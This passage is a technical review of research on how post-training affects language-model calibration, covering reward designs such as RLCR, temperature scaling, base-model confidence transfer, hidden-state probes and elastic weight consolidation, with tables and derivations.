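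In the second row, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered ECE on four of the six sets for Llama3-8B answering directly, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that it makes calibration worse. The prompts in that run never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had few if any stated scores to reward. When the prompts did ask for one, ECE was higher on five of the six sets. The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding stated confidence with a biased reward model, not from reinforcement learning as such.

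Correcting the reward model improved resolution less than it improved calibration. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.59 before reinforcement learning, 0.51 with the ordinary reward model and confidence prompts, and 0.56 with the corrected one. Most of the improvement in ECE on that dataset came from lower stated confidence rather than from better identification of the right answers.

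### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in RLVR, which normally pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their version, RLCR, the model also states a confidence q, and the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81.

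If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is p, the probability that the answer is right. When q = p, the expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore can't gain by giving a worse answer whose probability of being right is easier to estimate.

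Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the log score replaces the Brier score, the expected reward when the stated confidence q equals the probability p of being right is p + p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p). This is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right and 0 for one that is certainly wrong, so a model would get a higher expected reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence than by making an even-chance guess and stating 50% confidence.

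Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often lack the information it needed. Neither RLVR nor RLCR used a KL penalty. The table shows results for stated confidence on HotpotQA and on six other question sets that the models hadn't trained on.

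| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLVR lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy improved. After RLVR, the model got 37% of the questions wrong, and its Brier score was also 0.37. The error rate, ECE and Brier score would all match if the model stated a confidence of about 100% on every answer. The same holds on the other question sets, where the error rate was 46% and ECE and Brier score were both 0.46. The base model was already overconfident, with an average stated confidence of probably about 93%, and RLVR raised that to nearly 100%.

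The RLVR reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, which Damani and colleagues asked for only after training. So the reward didn't directly encourage the rise to near-certainty, unlike the sharpening of token probabilities, which follows from maximizing expected reward. The rise could be a side effect of learning to commit to answers, or even interference. The comparison with RLCR shows that scoring the stated confidence prevents the problem, but it doesn't quite show that the RLVR reward caused it.

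RLCR also prompts the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Giving the RLVR model the same prompt lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and telling the RLCR model to skip the discussion raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

Another run on math problems separates calibration from forgetting more directly. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with written analyses of their uncertainty, then trained it with RLCR. On question sets outside math, this version had an accuracy of 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. They tentatively attribute the difference to catastrophic forgetting. Yet its ECE was lower, at 0.18 against 0.25, and its AUROC was higher, at 0.66 against 0.60. If the model did forget, it became less accurate on these questions while its stated confidence became more reliable.

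### Training on wrong answers as well as right ones

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model about its errors. In STaR, an older method for teaching reasoning, a model attempts many problems, trains on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that this makes models overconfident because they never learn to recognize a failed solution. Their method also shows the model its own right and wrong solutions and trains it to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each is correct. The probability of "yes" then serves as the model's confidence in the solution.

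They trained six models for three rounds on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows results for four of them.

| Model | ECE, start | ECE, STaR | ECE, EPICAR | AUROC, start | AUROC, STaR | AUROC, EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
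| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

The evidence that training only on successes causes overconfidence is weaker than the paper suggests. STaR raised ECE substantially in Qwen-3-4B but barely changed it in the other three models. AUROC improved in Qwen-3-4B, so the model's confidence became better at ranking its solutions even as the confidence values moved further from its accuracy.

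Llama-3-3B's large improvement may come mainly from learning that it usually fails, which lowers ECE without improving resolution. After EPICAR, the model solved only 8.6% of the problems and had a Brier score of 0.097. A model that gave every solution an 8.6% chance of being correct would have scored better, at 0.078. The gains in the Qwen models are more convincing because AUROC rose as well.

In the two smallest models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, EPICAR raised ECE. The confidence values also transferred poorly to the easier problems of GSM8K. Qwen-3-8B reached 89.5% accuracy there with an AUROC of 0.72, up from 0.68 with STaR, but its ECE rose from 0.215 to 0.364. Because it got only 10.5% of the problems wrong, overconfidence can account for at most 0.105 of that ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence, perhaps because the model had learned to give low confidence on harder problems.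 Yeom and colleagues also conclude that their method is better at teaching a model to rank its solutions than at teaching it the right probabilities.

### Learning calibration anew

Damani and colleagues produced a calibrated model by using a better reward, but their results are not evidence that the base model's calibration was there all along. The base model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, so there was almost nothing in it to preserve. RLCR raised this to 0.69 using 20,000 graded questions. Even a model that had lost all its earlier uncertainty information could learn from those grades, for example, that it tends to fail when a paragraph is missing.

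One of their baselines gives better evidence that some information about which answers were right remained in the model's outputs after RLVR. The average token probability of the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, even though the model's stated confidence was at chance level. On math problems, the AUROC for average token probability was only 0.52. Damani and colleagues don't report this measure for the base model, so it isn't clear how much information RLVR removed.

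Another way to test this is to take the training targets from the model's own uncertainty. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and converted that spread into a probability of error. The conversion used a curve with two numbers fitted to the answers' grades, so the grades could set the scale of the probabilities but not the ranking of the questions. They then rewarded the model for stating an uncertainty close to that probability.

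With the sampling-based targets, ECE on trivia and search questions fell from 0.420 to 0.072 and AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82. A reward based on the Brier score, which relies on the grade of each answer, gave an ECE of 0.157 and an AUROC of 0.83. The two rewards differed most on GSM8K, which neither model had trained on. ECE there was 0.032 with the sampling-based targets and 0.333 with the Brier reward, about the same as the 0.322 before training. AUROC was 0.67 with either reward, so both models had learned to rank their answers on new questions, but only the one trained on the sampling-based targets stated accurate probabilities.

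The sampling-based targets could work this well only if the post-trained model's samples held useful uncertainty information that its stated confidence didn't show. At least some of that information therefore survived post-training or returned during it. Running the same measurement on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B would show how much was there before post-training, but Jenane and colleagues didn't do this.

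## Tests of whether the uncertainty information can be recovered

If post-training leaves a model's uncertainty information intact, a small correction should be enough to make the model calibrated again. A successful correction is stronger evidence that the information survived if it adds little from outside the model. A single fitted number can't hold information about thousands of different questions, so if the corrected confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, that ability was already in the model. A correction that draws on thousands of graded answers, or on a second model's confidence, could supply that ability itself.

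### One temperature for every question

The smallest correction is temperature scaling. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that dividing an RLHF model's logits by 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations. With two possible answers, this lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.9 to 0.71.

The same temperature worked on all three evaluations, which is stronger evidence that the uncertainty information can be recovered than a low ECE on one of them. A temperature can give a model with no resolution a perfect ECE on one question set, but the same temperature would be wrong for a set on which the model's accuracy is different. But the researchers described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

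Tests on newer models give mixed results. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature to graded MMLU questions as a baseline for their own method in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. ECE fell from 0.108 to 0.015 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.167 to 0.023 in Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.238 to 0.052 in Gemma-3-27B. Xiao and colleagues repaired calibration less completely in four models chosen for their poor calibration after RLHF or DPO. On a mix of general, medical and elementary science questions, ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.060–0.113.

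Their temperatures also transferred unevenly to ARC-Challenge, which wasn't part of that mix. They reduced ECE from 0.085 to 0.022 in Vicuna-7B but only from 0.133 to 0.116 in Olmo2-7B. If post-training had sharpened a calibrated model's probabilities by the same factor everywhere, one temperature would correct every question set equally well. The distortion in Olmo2-7B seems to differ between question sets, possibly because of interference or a reward that depends on more than correctness.

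### Rating the same answers with both models

ECE can fall even when a model has lost its resolution, so Brier scores make a better test. *BaseCal* contains the numbers for this comparison, although its aim was to improve calibration. Post-trained models answered questions, and each answer was rated in four ways: by the average token probability from the post-trained model, by the same average after temperature scaling with graded answers, by a probability computed from the post-trained model's hidden states, and by the average probability that the base model gave to the same tokens. The table shows the Brier scores.

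| Model and questions | Own confidence | After temperature scaling | From hidden states | Base model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.185 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.312 | 0.185 | 0.192 | 0.179 |
| Olmo2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.247 | 0.194 | 0.197 | 0.195 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.261 | 0.235 | 0.166 | 0.147 |
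| Olmo2-7B, MMLU | 0.276 | 0.228 | 0.177 | 0.172 |

Every column uses the same answers, so accuracy is the same across each row, and differences in the Brier score come only from calibration and resolution. On TriviaQA, Llama's rescaled confidence had about the same Brier score as the base model's confidence. Both had an ECE of about 0.03 or lower, so their resolution must have been about the same too. Olmo2-7B gave the same result, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse than its base model. On trivia, these models' confidence was still about as good at separating right answers from wrong ones as before post-training.

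On MMLU, by contrast, temperature scaling lowered Llama's ECE to 0.031, slightly below the base model's 0.038, but left its Brier score at 0.202, far above the base model's 0.147. Nearly all of the gap in Brier score must be a difference in resolution.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured confidence. DACA, another method in their comparison, also fits a single temperature. Its Brier scores on MMLU were 0.180 for Llama, 0.162 for Qwen and 0.190 for Olmo, which are better than those after ordinary temperature scaling but worse than the base models'.

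The hidden-state column shows that some of the missing information was in the post-trained model's hidden states. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a network computes for a token at each layer, and the output layer turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. *BaseCal* ran both versions of a model on the same questions and replies. It then used the results, without any graded answers, to train a linear map (a matrix and a constant vector) that turns the post-trained model's last hidden state into the base model's. It fed the mapped vectors to the base model's output layer and averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the reply.

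With the map, Llama's Brier score on MMLU was 0.150, nearly as good as the base model's. The map applies the same formula to every question, so it can only use information already in the post-trained model's hidden state. This is good evidence that the post-trained Llama retained most of the information that made the base model's confidence useful, although its token probabilities didn't reflect it.

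The map's success is harder to interpret than a success with temperature scaling would be. For a model of Llama's size, the map has about 17 million parameters, which the researchers fitted to the base model's own hidden states, so it could in principle have memorized the base model's behavior on particular questions. The researchers report that the map also worked well on questions that weren't used to fit it, which makes memorization unlikely.

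*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and lowered its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. DPO and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, made confidence less reliable. If all new training damaged uncertainty information through interference, supervised fine-tuning should have damaged it too. But the higher AUROC doesn't show that the model recovered lost information, because fine-tuning can also teach a model new ways to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

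### Probes of post-trained models

A probe is a small, usually linear model trained to predict a property from a network's hidden states. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) used probes to get confidence scores from nine reasoning models without graded answers or a base model.

The method samples two answers to each question and records only whether they agree. A single record is very noisy, but averaging over many questions reduces the noise. If a model gives 100 answers a token probability of about 0.95 each, and the second sample agrees with 70 of them, the corrected confidence for such answers is 0.7. The method fits a non-decreasing curve that makes this correction at every level of confidence. In another version, a linear probe first predicts agreement from the hidden state at the end of the reply, and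 the curve then corrects the probe's prediction.

Correcting the token probabilities in this way substantially reduced calibration error across five math and question-answering tasks, and the probe also improved resolution. In these models too, hidden states contained uncertainty information that the token probabilities didn't show.

The method's mathematical guarantee covers agreement between samples, not correctness, so the method would assign high confidence to a mistake that the model makes every time. The probes cover only post-trained models, so they show that useful information exists after post-training but not how much of the original information remains.

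Probes trained on graded answers need more caution, because the grades can teach the probe something that the model didn't represent as uncertainty. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* fine-tuned a 52-billion-parameter model that hadn't been through RLHF, using an added output to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion test. When the training also included story completion and two other tasks, AUROC on that test rose to 0.853. A good score on the kind of question used for training can therefore come partly from the training.

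### Comparing the two networks from the inside

A probe that transfers from a base model to its post-trained version largely avoids this problem. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers took simple statements, such as claims that a city is in a certain country, and averaged the base model's hidden states separately over the true and false ones. They then used the difference between the two averages, which is a direction in the space of hidden states, to classify new statements as true or false.

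They tested this direction on each of six datasets, building it from the other five each time. On the post-trained Llama's hidden states, the base model's direction classified between 81% and 99% of statements correctly. Its accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of a direction built from the post-trained model itself. Adding either direction to the post-trained model's hidden states was about equally effective at flipping the model's true-or-false answers.

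The labels were used to train the probe on the base model, so the probe can't have learned anything new about the post-trained model. The method can also detect changes. A similar direction, for refusing harmful requests, differed greatly between the base and post-trained models, and the base model's version generally failed to steer the post-trained one.

Du and colleagues also mapped where the models store facts. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from a true statement, and recorded how far the model's answer moved toward "true". On all seven datasets, the maps for the base and post-trained Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher. Hidden states from the base model almost always worked when they inserted them into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had apparently added new representations without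 disabling the old ones, which we would not expect if it had overwritten the model's knowledge.

These results concern factual knowledge and whether statements are true, not confidence itself. Recognizing that a statement puts a city in the wrong country is much easier than estimating the chance that one's answer to a hard medical question is right. The surviving truth direction makes it less likely that post-training destroyed the knowledge that good uncertainty estimates depend on. However, a model could keep that knowledge and still lose the estimates.

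Du and colleagues tested whether post-training causes overconfidence by altering entropy neurons, which would be a simple explanation and might allow a simple repair. These neurons have large output weights but hardly affect which token ranks first. They change the scale of all the logits together, much as a temperature does. The base and post-trained networks had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion may be too strong, because they didn't compare how strongly the neurons activate, and post-training could still have changed the signals that reach them.

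Luo, Wang and colleagues compared the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer as they answered MMLU questions. They applied the output layer to the hidden state at every layer to see which option each version gave the highest probability at that point. When both versions chose the same final answer, their probabilities stayed close throughout most of the network, and the post-trained version was more confident at the end. Luo and colleagues call this confidence drift. When the versions chose different answers, their probabilities suddenly diverged at an intermediate layer, which they call process drift.

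We would expect confidence drift if post-training had left the uncertainty information unchanged and only raised the final confidence. Process drift is harder to interpret. It means the computation has changed, but this may be because the post-trained model has learned a better answer, in which case its old uncertainty no longer applies.

### Brief retraining

Early research on forgetting measured how quickly a network could relearn lost material. Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test for calibration. They took the four models they had used for temperature scaling and fine-tuned them for five passes through 3,000 graded multiple-choice questions, using log loss on the correct letter. The table shows ECE on new questions from the same three sources and on ARC-Challenge.

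| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu 3) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

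Fine-tuning calibrated every model better than temperature scaling did on the familiar questions. On ARC-Challenge, it did much better in Olmo2-7B and Mistral-7B but no better in the other two. It also slightly improved accuracy on the familiar questions and largely preserved the results of preference training. GPT-4 chose the fine-tuned model's replies over the original's in between 46% and 62% of comparisons. A model can therefore give the replies that people prefer without being overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

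Xiao and colleagues explain this success with a theory about how accurate a calibrated model can be. Among all models with an ECE of zero, take the most accurate one, and call its accuracy a\* and its probability for option j of question x $p^*_j(x)$. For any other model with probabilities $\hat p_j(x)$ over k options, the target calibration error is

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl|p^*_j(x)-\hat p_j(x)\bigr|$$

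A version of ECE that covers all the options never exceeds this value. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any accuracy a, some model with that accuracy has a TCE of at most 2|a\* − a|, and none has a TCE below C|a\* − a|, where C is a constant between 0 and 1. For instance, if a\* is 60%, some model with 50% accuracy has a TCE of at most 0.2.

A model with accuracy below a\* can reach an ECE of zero without becoming less accurate. They call this the calibratable regime, and place most preference-trained models in it. Above a\* is the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error must remain. To raise accuracy further, they also trained the models to predict the text of the questions and added a penalty on calibration error. Llama's accuracy on the familiar sources rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 after the simpler fine-tuning.

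The boundary between the regimes is better understood as a limit on what a particular architecture and training method can reach than as a hard limit on confidence scores, since using a model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer always brings its ECE to zero. The boundary is also partly a matter of definition, because a calibrated model with an accuracy above a\* would raise a\*. Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find the boundary.

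The quick repair resembles spurious forgetting, in which a model still has the knowledge it seems to have lost. The improvement on ARC-Challenge fits this pattern because the models hadn't trained on questions from that source.

But a quick repair is evidence of surviving information only if a model without that information would take longer. Log loss on graded answers can also teach calibration to a model that never had it, as it did in the early epochs of the image classifier that Xie and colleagues trained from scratch. A proper test would use the same 3,000 questions to train a similar model that had never been well calibrated, and compare how fast the two models improved. Xiao and colleagues also didn't measure resolution, only ECE and accuracy, so the fine-tuned models may mainly have learned to be less confident.

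The TriviaQA results suggest a loss even shallower than spurious forgetting, since adjusting the temperature restored the Brier score without changing any weights. Spurious forgetting fits Llama's MMLU results better, because the uncertainty information was missing from the token probabilities but still present in the hidden states. *Know When You're Wrong* proposes supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation after reinforcement learning, a form of retraining that would add less outside information. If a model can regain its resolution by training on its own outputs, that is stronger evidence that the information survived than if it needs thousands of graded answers.

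### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Some methods use the base model to correct the calibration of its post-trained version without graded answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called DACA. It chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence, using only questions where both models choose the same option.

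Questions on which the base and post-trained models prefer different answers can push the fitted temperature too high. Suppose a question has two options, and the post-trained model gives A a probability of 0.95 while the base model gives it 0.3. Raising the temperature moves the post-trained model's probability for A closer to 0.3, but never below 0.5, which it approaches as the temperature goes to infinity. If many questions are like this, the fitted temperature makes the model underconfident on all of them. The base model's confidence is also a poor target for these questions, because it reflects how often the base model's own answer is right, and the post-trained model has given a different answer.

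With more than two options, disagreement doesn't always have this effect. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, derive the exact condition. For one question with K options, let $z_k$ be the post-trained model's logits, $p_k$ the base model's probabilities, and $q_k$ the post-trained model's probabilities after scaling. If β is 1 divided by the temperature, the slope of the KL divergence as β changes is

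$$\sum_k q_k z_k - \sum_k p_k z_k$$

At an infinite temperature, β is zero and every $q_k$ equals 1/K. Moving to a finite temperature helps if the slope there is negative, which means that

$$\sum_k p_k z_k > \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$$

For example, suppose the post-trained model's logits are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01. The models prefer different answers, but the best temperature is finite because the logits' average weighted by the base model's probabilities (2.86) is higher than their plain average (1.48). This is an exception to the DACA paper's claim that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below 1/K, since 0.20 is below 1/4.

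Ignoring every example where the base and post-trained models disagree also wastes a lot of data. In the *SupportCal* study, the median disagreement rate was 29% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 47% on MathQA. SupportCal keeps these examples but gives them less weight. If the base model puts 0.40 on its own choice and 0.36 on the post-trained model's choice, the method divides 0.36 by 0.40 to get 0.9. It then multiplies this by the average of the same ratio in a few base models of other sizes or from other developers. If that average is 0.5, the example gets a weight of 0.45, while examples where the models agree keep a weight of 1.

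The table shows average ECE for 12 post-trained models on MedMCQA and seven on MathQA. It includes CAPE, which uses only the post-trained model and averages its predictions over different orders of the answer options.

| Method | MedMCQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.319 | 0.264 |
| CAPE | 0.180 | 0.075 |
| DACA | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| SupportCal | 0.051 | 0.057 |

Dual-Align, from the study that described confidence drift and process drift, also fits one temperature. Where the two networks diverge, however, it compares how their support for the predicted answer is spread over the later layers instead of their final probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, its ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.015 for a temperature fitted to graded answers.

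A lower ECE from these methods is weak evidence that the post-trained model kept its uncertainty information. The base model supplies the target confidence level, and moving toward it can lower ECE even in a model with no resolution left. In one DACA experiment, Luo and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's confidence on MedMCQA using the base version of Gemma-3-12B, a model from a different company, and ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070. Gemma's probabilities can't show what GPT-4o retained from its own pretraining.

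The simplest method in *BaseCal* takes the confidence for each answer directly from the base model. On average, it lowered ECE by 43% compared with the best other methods that need no graded answers. It uses nothing from the post-trained model except the text of its answer, so it would work just as well if that model had lost all its uncertainty information.

Confidence taken from a base model is also a limited standard for what post-training should preserve. Zollo and colleagues found that it was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested, probably because base models are themselves poorly calibrated when they reason step by step, as Nakkiran and colleagues found on math problems. A post-trained model may therefore never have had good calibration to forget on tasks that need long reasoning.

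## Weight consolidation and other limits on weight change

Developers can try to preserve calibration during post-training instead of repairing it afterward. If interference causes the loss, they could limit how far training moves the weights that calibration depends on. Weight consolidation estimates which weights those are, while simpler methods restrict training without considering how important each weight is.

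### Old learning as a prior on the weights

The best-known form of weight consolidation is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They derive it from Bayes' rule. Let θ be the network's weights, $D_A$ the data for the old task and $D_B$ the data for the new one. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, then

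$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task. The old data appear only in the second term, which describes how probable each setting of the weights is after training on the old data. A developer who knew this probability distribution could discard the old data and use the distribution as a prior for the new task.

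Nobody can compute the distribution exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centered on the old weights. The precision (inverse variance) for weight i is its Fisher information $F_i$, which measures how strongly the network's outputs on old data respond to a small change in that weight. Minus the logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the training loss becomes

$$L_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(F_1\Delta_1^2 + F_2\Delta_2^2 + \dots\right)$$

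where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\Delta_i$ is how far weight i has moved from its old value, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for important weights.

Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at 0, and the new loss for each is half its squared distance from 1. Their importances F are 10 and 0.1, and λ is 1. Each weight w then minimizes ½(w − 1)² + ½Fw², which is smallest at w = 1/(1 + F). The important weight settles at 0.09 and the unimportant one at 0.91. The table compares this with no penalty and with a uniform penalty that gives both weights the average importance of 5.05. Damage to the old task is ½Fw², summed over the two weights.

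| Penalty | Important weight | Unimportant weight | New loss | Damage to old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Uniform | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| EWC | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The uniform penalty does worse than EWC on both tasks because it restricts the weight that could have moved safely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network on several versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Ordinary training made the network forget the first version. A uniform penalty reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second version well, while EWC let it do well on both.

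EWC works in this example because most of the new learning can happen in the unimportant weight. If interference causes overconfidence, post-training may also be able to preserve calibration by mostly changing unimportant weights. But if the new objective itself favors overconfidence on the old questions, meeting it requires changing the important weight, and λ only sets the tradeoff between the new objective and the old calibration.

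### From weights to output probabilities

EWC should protect calibration, and not just accuracy, because of how it defines importance. As van de Ven (2025) explains in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, the definition is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

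with the derivative taken at the old weights. The inputs x come from the old data, but the answers y come from the old model's own output distribution. A weight therefore counts as important if it affects the probability of any answer the model might give, even if changing it would leave the top answer the same.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, connect this to the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions. For a weight change Δ, the divergence is the average of log p(y | θ) − log p(y | θ + Δ) over the old model's answers. A second-order Taylor expansion turns this into

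$$-\Delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p] - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \log p]\,\Delta$$

The first expectation is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients cancel. The second is minus the Fisher information matrix F, which leaves

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$$

With the full matrix, then, the EWC penalty is approximately λ times the KL divergence from the old outputs.

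The approximation is good for small changes. If a single logit gives "yes" a probability p, its Fisher information is p(1 − p), or 0.24 at p = 0.6. Raising the logit by 0.2 moves the probability from 0.6 to 0.65, and the estimated divergence is 0.0048, compared with a true value of 0.0047. Raising it by 2, as in the earlier example of reward training, moves the probability to 0.917, and the estimate is 0.48, compared with a true value of 0.38.

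Keeping the divergence small protects calibration. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence averages 0.005 over a set of questions, the probability of a given answer moves by at most 0.05 on average. The penalty is also strongest where overconfidence does the most harm, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an answer with probability 0.5 and about 0.01 for one with probability 0.99.

But the protection applies only near the data on which the developer measured the weights' importance. A penalty based on encyclopedia articles doesn't necessarily protect calibration on exam questions, and one based on plain multiple-choice questions doesn't necessarily protect the calibration of percentages stated in a chat. Measuring importance on a base model's replies in a chat format might not help either, because the base model may already be poorly calibrated in that format.

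Practical versions of EWC keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, because the full matrix for a network with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries. The diagonal ignores interactions between weights. Suppose two weights add up to one logit. Raising both by 1 changes the logit by 2, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves it unchanged. The diagonal penalty is the same for both changes, but the full penalty is twice the diagonal penalty for the first and zero for the second. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) computed the full matrix for a small image generator and found that the diagonal missed nearly all of it. The diagonal may approximate the full matrix better in language models, which have a different structure.

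Many implementations also use the correct labels in place of the model's own answers, which gives what researchers call the empirical Fisher. For a single logit, if "yes" is right a fraction a of the time, this equals

$$a(1-p)^2 + (1-a)p^2 = (p-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The empirical value matches the true value, p(1 − p), when the model is calibrated. If an overconfident model assigns a probability of 0.95 to an answer that is right 60% of the time, the empirical value is 0.36 and the true value is 0.05. Using the empirical value is therefore safer for protecting a calibrated base model than an already overconfident assistant.

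Van de Ven tested how these choices affect accuracy by training a network on five image tasks in sequence. Average final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 84.9% with the exact one. Computing the exact version on only 500 old examples per task gave 84.6%, so a developer may not need much old data. On an easier set of tasks, the best value of λ varied by orders of magnitude depending on how the Fisher information was computed, so a value copied from another study may be far too low or too high.

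### Weight consolidation in large language models

Few researchers have tested whether weight consolidation preserves calibration in large language models, and most applications report only accuracy or log loss. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained all the weights of a post-trained 2-billion-parameter model on Lithuanian web text. They measured each weight's importance on MMLU because the model's original training data wasn't available. Without a penalty, the model lost much of its accuracy on English benchmarks. EWC reduced this drop on all seven benchmarks and improved accuracy on five of the seven Lithuanian versions. When the penalty strength λ was above 10¹¹, the model barely changed.

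The model also kept its ability to solve the word problems in GSM8K, so some of the protection extended beyond the questions used to measure importance. As λ increased, its perplexity on English questions and answers approached that of the original model. This suggests that its probabilities stayed close to their old values, but perplexity depends on both knowledge and calibration, and Šliogeris and colleagues didn't measure calibration separately.

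Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, apply a similar penalty only to the small matrices that LoRA adds to a network. They estimate importance from substitute datasets, because developers rarely release their pretraining data. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on math, the penalty improved the trade-off between learning math and keeping earlier abilities. They measure forgetting only as a drop in accuracy, which leaves out calibration.

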